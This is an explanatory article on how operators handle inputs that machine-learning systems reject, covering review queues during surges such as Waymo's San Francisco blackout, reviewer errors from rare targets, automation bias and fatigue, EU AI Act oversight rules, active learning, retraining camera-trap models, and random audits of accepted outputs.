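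When many cars receive the same answer, any mistake in it also affects them all. Some traffic lights in a blacked-out region may still work, and police officers were directing traffic at some San Francisco intersections. The answer should cover only the question that staff have checked, such as how to treat a dark signal, and should expire when conditions change. A car that detects an officer in the intersection still has to treat that as a separate case.

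### What has happened since

At the city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had trained more hotline staff and created a system to prioritise urgent problems. But according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many agents it has for each car, or when it would add capacity. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had not paused the service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates for restoring electricity were too optimistic.

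California changed its rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026 (California Assembly Transportation Committee, 2026). Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can issue electronic orders to keep cars out of an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

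Three days later, Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again, after more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) describes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents. Lurie also cited reports that the controls that let emergency workers move the cars by hand had not worked as designed. The article doesn't establish whether another backlog of requests caused the gridlock, so we can't use the episode to judge Waymo's fix for dark signals.

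### Comparing the remedies

To compare the remedies, suppose that 1,600 of the 2,400 cases an hour in the invented surge share one cause and the other 800 are the usual mix. Each remedy starts ten minutes into the surge, when 200 cases are waiting, except the priority rule, which is always in place.

| Remedy | Longest wait | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | |
| Answer the most urgent 10% first | Seconds for urgent cases, 32 minutes for the rest | Someone has to identify the urgent cases |
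| Give one answer to all cases with the shared cause | 5 minutes | A wrong answer affects all of them |
| Change the threshold so that rejections halve | 10 minutes | More errors among accepted inputs |
| Add ten reviewers | 5 minutes | Trained people must be on call |
| Withdraw the service, if this stops new requests at once | 10 minutes | Users lose the service |

Reviewing cases in order of urgency takes little effort to set up and protects the cases that matter most, but it doesn't shorten the queue. Urgency depends on the consequences of waiting, so a car blocking a fire engine should come before one that has waited longer in an empty side street. A car's software may not detect that the car is in the way, which is another reason to give emergency workers a staffed phone line.

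Under Chow's rule, the confidence threshold for accepting an input should fall when rejections become more burdensome, as they do when the queue is long. Lowering it is reasonable for questions that the system nearly always gets right, but risky as a general response to an emergency, because unusual conditions bring unfamiliar inputs, which the system may accept with high confidence.

Spare staff can handle a surge in requests even when nobody knows its cause. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Cummings and Koopman both want additional permit requirements for companies with fleets above a certain size. That makes sense, since a larger fleet sends more requests when it meets the same problem. But extra staff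 can't help if an outage cuts off the phone network, so the cars still need a safe holding action that doesn't depend on a reply.

Withdrawing the service works best early. The city's reports of incidents peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, and cars returning to a depot may still have to cross dark intersections. Operators do better to restrict new trips as soon as the expected wait approaches its limit. Zoox described such a policy in a letter that Senator Markey's office published alongside Interiano's. The company monitors how busy its agents are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more agents or transfer requests to another centre.

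A sensible plan for most systems combines a permanent priority rule, automatic grouping of similar cases, a small reserve of trained reviewers and a fixed point at which the operator starts to reduce the service. The operator should rehearse the plan with a simulated surge, because a quiet month provides no evidence that it works.

### People miss rare targets more often

Reviewers with plenty of time can still make mistakes, particularly when what they are looking for is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

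In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued instead that people got used to pressing the "no" button and often noticed the target just too late. When participants could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) found that a correction button didn't solve the problem in more difficult searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. A correction button is therefore worth having, but it isn't a complete remedy.

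Evidence on whether radiologists miss more abnormalities when they are rare is mixed. *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur and colleagues, 2003) found no significant effect as the share of cases with abnormalities varied from 2% to 28%. *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a study in which 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without were added to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Cancer is rare in that workload, and radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed only 12%. Radiologists may be more willing to report cancer in a test, where a false alarm doesn't affect a patient, but that is also a reason not to trust accuracy figures from tests with an even mix.

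The effect could change the best plan for the waste plant described earlier, where only about 1.2% of the items that the X-ray cleared were batteries. If the person checking those items missed 30% of the batteries, as Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers did when targets were similarly rare, using the X-ray alone would be slightly cheaper.

A reject option can reduce the problem, because dangerous or unfamiliar things are usually more common among rejected inputs than among all inputs. A system that rejects too much loses that advantage because it fills the queue with ordinary pictures, giving reviewers more work and less reason to expect anything unusual.

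### Reviewers follow the machine's suggestion

People also tend to accept a computer's answer even when they could have found the right one themselves, which is known as automation bias. To measure it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

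| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study used far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, so the overall harm in practice should be smaller.

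The system's suggested labels are a poor guide for reviewing rejected inputs, because the system rejects inputs when its label is doubtful. In the invented example from the first section, a reviewer who always agreed with the system would be wrong on two thirds of the rejected images.

The easiest countermeasure is to hide the system's guess until the reviewer has answered. If the guess differs from the reviewer's answer, the software can then show it and prompt the reviewer to look again, much as the German screening programme's safety net did. This takes longer than approving a suggestion. If reviewers in a trial are more accurate on some types of case when they see the guess first, the designer can show it first for those cases only.

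A system that hides its guess from reviewers can still show them why it rejected the image. Reasons such as "the picture is blurred" or "two labels scored about equally" show reviewers what to check without revealing which label the system preferred.

### Fatigue and drift

Reviewers' accuracy can change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, 1,000 healthy cases would produce about 173 false alarms early and 283 later. These figures don't show that tired readers miss more cancers, because specificity measures only how often they correctly clear healthy cases.

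The same paper analysed people who had labelled small everyday photographs online. Nine annotators passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. This is weak evidence that labelling generally tires people, because a few of the more than 2,500 annotators in the dataset would show such a fall by chance. However, it shows that an attention check can miss a decline in accuracy.

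A trial of nearly 1.2 million women found little sign that radiologists miss more cancers towards the end of a batch of mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the two radiologists who read each batch work through it in either the same order or opposite orders. If fatigue reduced accuracy, opposite orders should help, because each radiologist would be fresh for the cases the other read when tired. The cancer detection rate was 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. Fatigue may matter more in other work or over longer periods, so an operator should plot reviewers' accuracy by hour instead of assuming a decline.

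*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* proposes a routing rule that sends an expert fewer cases when the expert's recent answers have been less accurate. The rule improved the whole system's accuracy in simulations, some of which used real annotators' accuracy curves. But it needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right, and in a hospital that feedback can take months. It also sends the cases it withholds from the expert back to the model. If the model has already rejected an input because it is unfamiliar, a rested reviewer would be a better choice.

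Drift can also develop over periods longer than a shift, as reviewers may forget rules they rarely use or gradually become stricter or more lenient. Waymo retrains its remote agents every six months and immediately suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent completes more training. Tesla randomly audits past requests and takes an agent off duty for coaching if it finds a gap in knowledge. These checks can catch errors that show up in the recording. They are less useful if the auditor sees the same poor picture and the agent's answer, since the auditor may then make the same mistake.

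### Planted images, second readings and breaks

Airports test their security staff with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. A review queue can test its reviewers the same way, using recorded cases whose answers are certain.

Planted test cases measure how often reviewers miss something, which ordinary records can't do if nobody checks the cases reviewers cleared. If one case in 50 is a test, a reviewer who handles 80 cases an hour gets about 13 tests in an eight-hour day and 100 in less than two working weeks. A reviewer who misses 30 of the 100 has a true miss rate of roughly 22% to 40% on cases of that kind. Ten tests would leave too much uncertainty to justify criticising anyone.

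Tests may also counter the effect of targets being rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching for rare targets mainly became less willing to say "yes", while their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed about the same. Several attempts to correct this failed, but after a short period of practice with many targets and immediate feedback, people did better when targets became rare again. An operator could therefore start each shift with a few minutes of this practice, as well as scattering tests through the day.

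Planted cases are limited because reviewers may learn to recognise the test pictures, and because the library contains only things that somebody has thought of. For a driverless car, the software must keep recorded test scenes separate from live requests, so that an answer to a test can never move a real vehicle. It should also stop sending tests during a surge in live requests.

A test measures how often reviewers make mistakes, but an independent second reading catches individual mistakes. Two reviewers may still miss the same hard cases, as two sensors can, and both are more likely to miss rare ones. A second reading also doubles the work. At 800 cases an hour and 30 seconds per reading, two readings would keep more than 13 reviewers busy, so a team of ten would fall behind even without a surge. It takes less work to reserve the second reading for answers that would do the most harm if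 wrong, as with the school bus in Austin.

Breaks also increase the number of staff needed. May Mobility requires its remote agents to take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes they work. To keep ten people at their desks under that rule, a company has to schedule 12 (10 × 85/75 = 11.3, rounded up), plus cover for lunch. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with a lunch break and other breaks, and instructs staff to leave their desks during each one. Neither company gave accuracy figures by hour of shift, so their letters don't show which schedule works better.

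### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

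Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a second check for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The software should therefore hide each person's answer from the other until both have decided. Some police, border and migration uses are exempt from the two-person requirement.

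These rules don't apply yet. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates for the part of the Act containing Article 14: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Cars mostly fall under separate EU vehicle-safety rules instead.

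Article 14 doesn't set a maximum wait, a number of reviewers or an acceptable miss rate. A company could give its reviewers a stop button and a warning about automation bias and still leave them with a queue they can't clear. An assessor should therefore also ask for the longest wait in a simulated surge and the miss rate on planted cases.

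## Labelling rejected inputs, auditing accepted ones and retraining

When a person identifies a rejected input, their answer decides what happens to that item, and the software can also store it as a label for training the next model. But the two uses differ in which inputs a person needs to review, what answer they need to give and how quickly they need to give it.

| | Deciding this case | Teaching the next model |
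|---|---|---|
| Answer needed | An action, such as "remove it" | A class and often an outline, such as "vape, in this corner" |
| Deadline | Seconds to weeks | The next retraining |
| Inputs | Every rejected input that needs an answer | A selection that the model can learn from |
| Effect of a mistake | One wrong decision | Possibly many wrong decisions later |

A reviewer at the waste plant who has ten seconds can press "remove", but that doesn't show whether the item was a vape or a musical greeting card, so it can't serve as that label when training the next model. The plant can record the action immediately and have someone identify a selection of the items later.

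*A Case for Rejection in Low Resource ML Deployment* (White, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) discusses an app for Indian cotton farmers that counts the pests in a photograph and advises the farmer what to do. The paper proposed that the app give no advice on a photo it rejects but keep the photo for the dataset. The photo may improve the model for next season, but the farmer still needs advice from another source this season.

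### From rejected inputs to a new class

*OpenGCD* (2023) divides open-world recognition into rejecting unknown inputs, labelling them, and learning the new classes while still recognising the old ones. A deployed system needs several more steps.

The process starts by saving each rejected picture with its time, camera, scores and reason for rejection. The record should also include how the picture was chosen for labelling, because people often reuse labels long after the model that selected the pictures is gone.

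The next step is to remove near-duplicates. Wildlife cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique take two photographs each time something triggers them, and the two usually look much alike. Labelling both doubles the work and adds little to what the model learns. Duplicates can also make a test unreliable if one copy is in the test set and another is in the training data. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, checked 21,640 British wildlife pictures intended for testing, found that 1,039 were already in the training archive, and removed every sequence that contained one.

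The software then groups similar pictures. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and pictures that the network treats as similar have embeddings close together. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes clustering, which groups neighbouring embeddings, as an efficient way to find new classes. One person can label a whole group after looking at a few of its pictures. But the groups depend on what the network has learned to distinguish. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021), Miao, Liu and colleagues searched for the closest matches to a banded mongoose, and the top two were slender mongooses. The person should therefore look at pictures from the edge of a group as well as its centre.

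Once someone has labelled the selected pictures, the operator decides whether any group of them needs its own class. In *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021), a person picks the classes of interest from a possibly large number of unknowns. A useful test is whether the system should treat the new thing differently. British conservationists need separate classes for red and grey squirrels because the law protects red squirrels and lists grey ones as invasive. If the pictures in a group were all taken through a wet lens, the operator should clean the lens instead of adding a class.

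Each class added to a model is another label it can wrongly assign. Fergus retrained DeepFaune, an openly available French wildlife model, on 28 British classes. On pictures from other people's cameras, the new model labelled 407 roe deer pictures (7.6%) as fallow deer, a species that wasn't in the test. A newer version of DeepFaune made that mistake on only a handful of pictures. Fergus's model also wrongly labelled 91 pictures as muntjac, a small deer, and missed the three real muntjac pictures.

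### Retraining without losing what worked

The easiest way to add a class is to store the average embedding of its labelled pictures and assign each new picture to the class with the nearest average. This leaves the other averages unchanged, but it works only if the network's embeddings already separate the new class from the old ones. Otherwise the network has to change, which can do more harm than good.

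In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this on wildlife cameras that had each run for at least six months. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days, retrained the model on all labels so far, and tested it on the next period. The table shows average accuracy for 20 of the cameras, with every species counting equally.

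| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, a general model of living things, unchanged | 75.8% |
| Retrained in the ordinary way on all past labels | 53.2% |
| Retrained with two changes | 82.2% |

Ordinary retraining made the model worse on all 20 cameras. One cause was the imbalance between species. Across the full set of 546 cameras, the two most common species at a camera had about 4,500 pictures on average, and the two rarest had about 49. The other cause was seasonal change in the background and the mix of animals.

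One of the two changes was to train only a small set of added weights, which preserves more of the original model's knowledge. The other was to correct for how common each species is. During training, the loss for a picture of species y is

−log(n_y × e^(s_y) / Σ n_c × e^(s_c)),

where s_c is the network's score for species c, n_c is its number of training pictures, and the sum runs over all species. With 4,500 pictures of deer and 49 of foxes, equal scores would make "deer" about 92 times as likely as "fox". The network must therefore give a fox picture a much higher fox score to get it right. In use, the system drops the counts and compares the scores alone, so the network no longer favours deer just for being common.

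Even with both changes, retraining made the model worse on five of the 20 cameras. Jeon and colleagues also tried to predict from unlabelled pictures whether an update would help, but their two simple methods did only about as well as guessing. The operator should therefore test the old and new models on the same recent, randomly chosen pictures, class by class, and keep the old model if the new one does worse on an important class. Archiving older models is also worthwhile, because next winter's pictures may look more like last winter's than this autumn's.

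The threshold also needs resetting, since a score of 0.8 from the new model may not mean what it did before. Fergus chose new thresholds using pictures from the training archive and applied them to the other people's cameras. Overall accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 88.9%. The model labelled fewer empty pictures as animals but missed more real animals. Thresholds tuned on old sites may therefore bring little benefit at new ones.

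### Choosing which pictures to label

Choosing the pictures that will teach a model most is called active learning. The table compares four ways to choose them.

| Label first | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The most uncertain | Known classes are easy to confuse | Picks near-duplicates and pictures that people find hard too |
| The most varied | The site is new and the scores are unreliable | Spends labels on oddities that never recur |
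| The most frequent | One unfamiliar thing causes many rejections | Neglects rare dangers |
| The most costly if wrong | Some mistakes do far more harm than others | Needs an estimate of how often each mistake happens |

McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) reviewed 164 studies in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* and found that most applied projects choose what to label by the model's uncertainty. The largest gains came from combining uncertainty with variety. Either one alone was sometimes no better than picking pictures at random, and in one study uncertainty did worse for much of the training. In *A model-agnostic active learning approach for animal detection from camera traps*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) combine the two without access to the model's internals, which would suit an operator whose model belongs to a supplier.

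These methods are designed to improve accuracy, but the operator may care more about cost. Suppose the waste plant rejects 900 drinks pouches and 60 vapes a month. If each harmless pouch costs about $0.50 to X-ray and review, teaching the model to recognise pouches would save up to $450 a month. Suppose the camera also mistakes 20 other vapes a month for bottles, and each one it lets through costs the plant $50. Teaching the model to recognise vapes would then save up to $1,000 a month, although vapes are much rarer in the queue. The plant can't work out the second saving from its rejected items, because the 20 missed vapes aren't among them.

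### How much labelling active learning saves

*ShadowWolf* (2025), a paper on recognising wolves in camera pictures, cites a project that cut human labelling by 99.5%, but adds that new classes, seasons and habitats remain difficult. McEwen and colleagues explain that labelling savings above 99% can mislead because a collection of millions of wildlife pictures contains so many near-duplicates and easy cases that a small random sample might train the model nearly as well. In the seven studies they reviewed that reported a saving and also tested random selection, the average saving was 64%.

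Fergus's results show how redundant such collections can be. With all 42,719 training pictures, the British model was right on 87.9% of the test pictures, averaged over three training runs. With a tenth of them, chosen without active learning, it was right on 88.7%. This result depended on starting from a model that could already recognise European wildlife.

Most of the reviewed studies also simulated labelling by revealing existing human labels, so they counted the labels but not the time each one takes. If the chosen pictures take three times as long to label as random ones, needing 64% fewer labels saves no time, because labelling 36 chosen pictures takes as long as labelling 108 random ones.

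In the Gorongosa study, Miao and colleagues had people label only the pictures on which the model had low confidence. In an experiment with existing data, this meant labelling 21.3% of the new training pictures. The updated model averaged 77.2% accuracy across species, compared with 75.8% for ordinary retraining with every picture labelled. The researchers then ran a model on 623,333 new, unlabelled pictures from the same park, and it again accepted 78.7% and left 21.3% for people.

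Two experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen accepted pictures and agreed with the model on 88.6% of them. At that rate, about 56,000 of the roughly 490,000 accepted pictures had a wrong label. The method also trains the next model on accepted labels, which could pass on some of these mistakes.

### New places and new seasons

Accuracy at familiar sites is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. Fergus's model scored 0.99 on held-out pictures from its own archive but 0.84 on pictures from other people's cameras. The score combines false alarms and misses and is averaged over species. In Jeon and colleagues' study, the unchanged BioCLIP 2 was over 90% accurate at 161 of the 546 cameras but 50% to 80% accurate at another 162.

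White and colleagues similarly found that a cotton app model trained only on earlier seasons counted pests less accurately with each new season, and that adding pictures from the current season always helped. As more farmers joined, they photographed pests on plastic tarpaulins and dirty paper instead of the clean white sheet in the instructions.

These results suggest labelling pictures from new places and seasons before labelling more pictures of familiar scenes. The first batch from each new site should include some randomly chosen pictures, so the operator can measure how well the existing model works there before deciding whether to retrain.

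### Labels from another sensor

A second sensor can provide labels for the first sensor's pictures. When the waste plant's X-ray finds a battery in a rejected item, the software can label the matching camera picture "battery" without human input.

The X-ray's mistakes then become mistakes in the training data. In the invented example, a third of the X-ray's alarms are false, so a third of the "battery" labels would be wrong. Having a person confirm those alarms was a waste of money when they were used only to decide what to remove. It may be worth paying someone to open a few dozen flagged items a day if the alarms are also used as training labels, since a wrong label can affect many later decisions.

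The 1,730 items that the X-ray clears can easily be labelled "no battery", and only about 1.2% of those labels would be wrong. The wrong labels would be on items whose batteries the X-ray can't detect, so the camera would learn to miss the same batteries and the two checks would become less independent. Labels also have to describe something visible in the picture. If a battery is sealed inside a toy, a "battery" label may teach the camera that all such toys contain batteries.

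There is little field evidence on how well this works for wildlife. Only one of the 164 studies that McEwen and colleagues reviewed combined several kinds of sensor, and in that study repeated retraining was only a plan.

### Pictures that experts can't name

Some rejected pictures show only a leg or a dark shape. The Gorongosa team gave these broad labels such as "unknown antelope" and "unknown bird". A broad label can still be correct, so it is better than forcing a guess that may be wrong and training the model on it. The cotton app's annotators often disagreed about unusual photos, and that disagreement is worth recording too.

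A picture that an expert labels "unknown" can sometimes be identified later. In Gorongosa, the model labelled one "unknown antelope" as a hartebeest, and wildlife experts who looked again agreed. The operator should keep such pictures, leave them out of species training for now, and review them when a better model or another photograph of the same animal is available.

Items that experts can't name still belong in the error statistics, because dropping them would hide uncertainty about the error rate. If experts can't name 100 of 2,000 rejected items and 40 of the other 1,900 have a wrong final label, the error rate is between 2% (40 in 2,000) and 7% (140 in 2,000).

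### Motional's falling share of obstacle requests

Driverless-car companies also learn from the cases they send to people. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office, Motional wrote that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its requests for remote help in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. It attributed the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. It also said that driving plans reviewed by its agents can become training data, but didn't say how much of the improvement came from them.

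The change in share doesn't by itself show that total requests fell. Suppose there were 100 requests per 10,000 miles in 2022. The last three rows all match Motional's later figure.

| Requests per 10,000 miles (invented) | Static obstacles | Everything else | Total | Obstacle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Later, if other requests stayed the same | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 | 6% |
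| Later, if the total stayed the same | 6 | 94 | 100 | 6% |
| Later, if the total doubled | 12 | 188 | 200 | 6% |

Obstacle requests probably became rarer, because otherwise the total number of requests would have had to grow fifteenfold. But the total could have fallen by nearly 90% or doubled. Requests per mile would show whether requests became rarer overall, but the companies withheld that figure from Senator Markey's office. Waymo said only that its own rate had fallen materially.

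The figures may also not describe Motional's current service. The company wrote its letter in March 2026, before it launched fully driverless rides in December (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*).

### What rejected inputs can't reveal

If people label only rejected inputs, they will never find the unknowns that the system mistakenly accepted. Labelling more of the review queue doesn't help, and the queue may get shorter if the system starts accepting a new kind of object with high confidence.

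Leopards had returned to Gorongosa National Park and conservationists had reintroduced African wild dogs, but the model's training data included neither species. The model flagged 20 of 24 wild dog pictures and 4 of 5 leopard pictures for people to check. It accepted the other five as something else, so a reviewer who checked only the flagged pictures would have missed them.

A system can also miss an object before the classifier can reject it. Many wildlife systems first run a detector to find animals and then classify what it finds. In Fergus's test, the British system gave no animal label to 111 pictures that contained an animal. In 95 of them, the detector had found nothing, so the classifier never received the picture. An audit therefore has to include pictures that the system discarded as empty.

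*Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (Abrahao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an automatic search for missed unknowns. The method takes a random sample of recent inputs and temporarily labels them all "new". It then repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the combined old and new data and uses it to relabel the rest. A bottle in the sample will usually get the label "bottle" back because it closely resembles the known bottles, while a vape tends to stay "new" because it fits no known class.

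The method needs no human labels, but it assumes that the unknown objects form a group clearly separate from the known classes. It isn't designed to find a single strange object, and it could still miss a vape that looks almost exactly like a bottle. It's best used to list possible unknown objects for a person to check.

### The random audit

A random audit estimates how many errors remain among accepted inputs. Suppose the waste plant, which accepts 98,000 items a day, checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The plant can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but there could still be up to about 980 errors a day.

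As a quick rule, if n checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error, or ten days at 300 a day, if neither the waste nor the model changes meanwhile. If the plant finds one error in 300 checks, the upper limit rises from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor catches every error, but people often miss rare targets. If the auditor overlooks 30% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.4%, or nearly 1,400 errors a day. An auditor looking at the same camera picture also can't see a battery hidden inside a toy, so the plant should X-ray the audited items and open some of them.

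Existing labels can be wrong too. Fergus looked at 48 pictures that earlier labellers had marked as empty but the model had classified as containing an animal, and found that at least five did.

A random audit is good at measuring common errors but bad at finding rare ones. The five missed wild dog and leopard pictures were among about 490,000 accepted ones, so a random sample of 1,000 had about a 1% chance of including any of them. Reviewers could instead search the accepted pictures for embeddings similar to that of a wild dog picture the model did flag. This may find more wild dogs, but it doesn't measure the overall error rate.

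Labels chosen for training shouldn't be used to measure accuracy or set thresholds. McEwen and colleagues point out that uncertain pictures are harder than average, so testing a model on them underestimates its accuracy. They recommend setting aside a separate random sample and including its cost in the labelling budget.

An operator can check risky inputs at a higher rate if it then weights each group's error rate by the size of the group. Suppose 8,000 of the items the plant accepts each day score just above the threshold and the other 90,000 score well above it. The plant checks 200 from each group and finds 10 errors in the first and one in the second. The estimate is 5% of 8,000 plus 0.5% of 90,000, or 850 errors a day. Treating the 400 checks as one random sample would give 2,695.

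### Measuring the whole arrangement

The classifier's accuracy describes only one part of the system. An operator or assessor also needs to know what happens after a rejection, which the measures below cover.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Final error after review | Wrong accepted inputs plus wrong reviewed inputs, divided by all inputs | Leaving out items nobody could name |
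| Time to resolution | Time from rejection to final action, for the typical case and the slowest 5% | Leaving out cases that never got an answer |
| Share escalated | Inputs sent to a person, divided by all inputs | Accepting more unknowns makes it fall |
| Missed unknowns | Unfamiliar inputs found in a random audit, scaled up to all accepted inputs | Small samples and auditors' mistakes |
| Results by group | Each measure above for each site, season, class or group of people | Groups with too few cases |

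Splitting the final error by source shows where improvement would help most. Suppose 0.2% of the plant's 98,000 accepted items are wrong, and 2% of its 2,000 rejected items are still wrong after review. There are then 196 errors among accepted items and 40 among reviewed ones, or about 0.24% of all items. Halving the reviewers' mistakes would remove 20 errors a day, while cutting the errors among accepted items by 15% would remove 29.

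The share of pictures a system sends to people is hard to interpret without knowing how many unfamiliar ones it misses. Miao and colleagues compared two ways of calculating confidence that sent similar shares of pictures to people, 19.1% and 20.5%. The first, an ordinary confidence score, flagged 59.3% of pictures from unfamiliar classes, while the second flagged 90.1%. However, the researchers had tuned the second method with pictures from those same classes. It flagged 75.7% of pictures from unfamiliar classes that weren't used in tuning.

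A system with good average results can also work badly for a particular group. Fergus's model was right on 88.8% of pictures overall but on none of those showing muntjac, and a medical system may defer some groups of patients far more often than others. Checking each group separately takes many more audits. To show that the error rate is below 1% at each of 20 cameras, an operator needs about 300 checks per camera with no errors found, or 6,000 in total. If that is too many, the operator can start with the newest sites and the groups for which a mistake would do the most harm.
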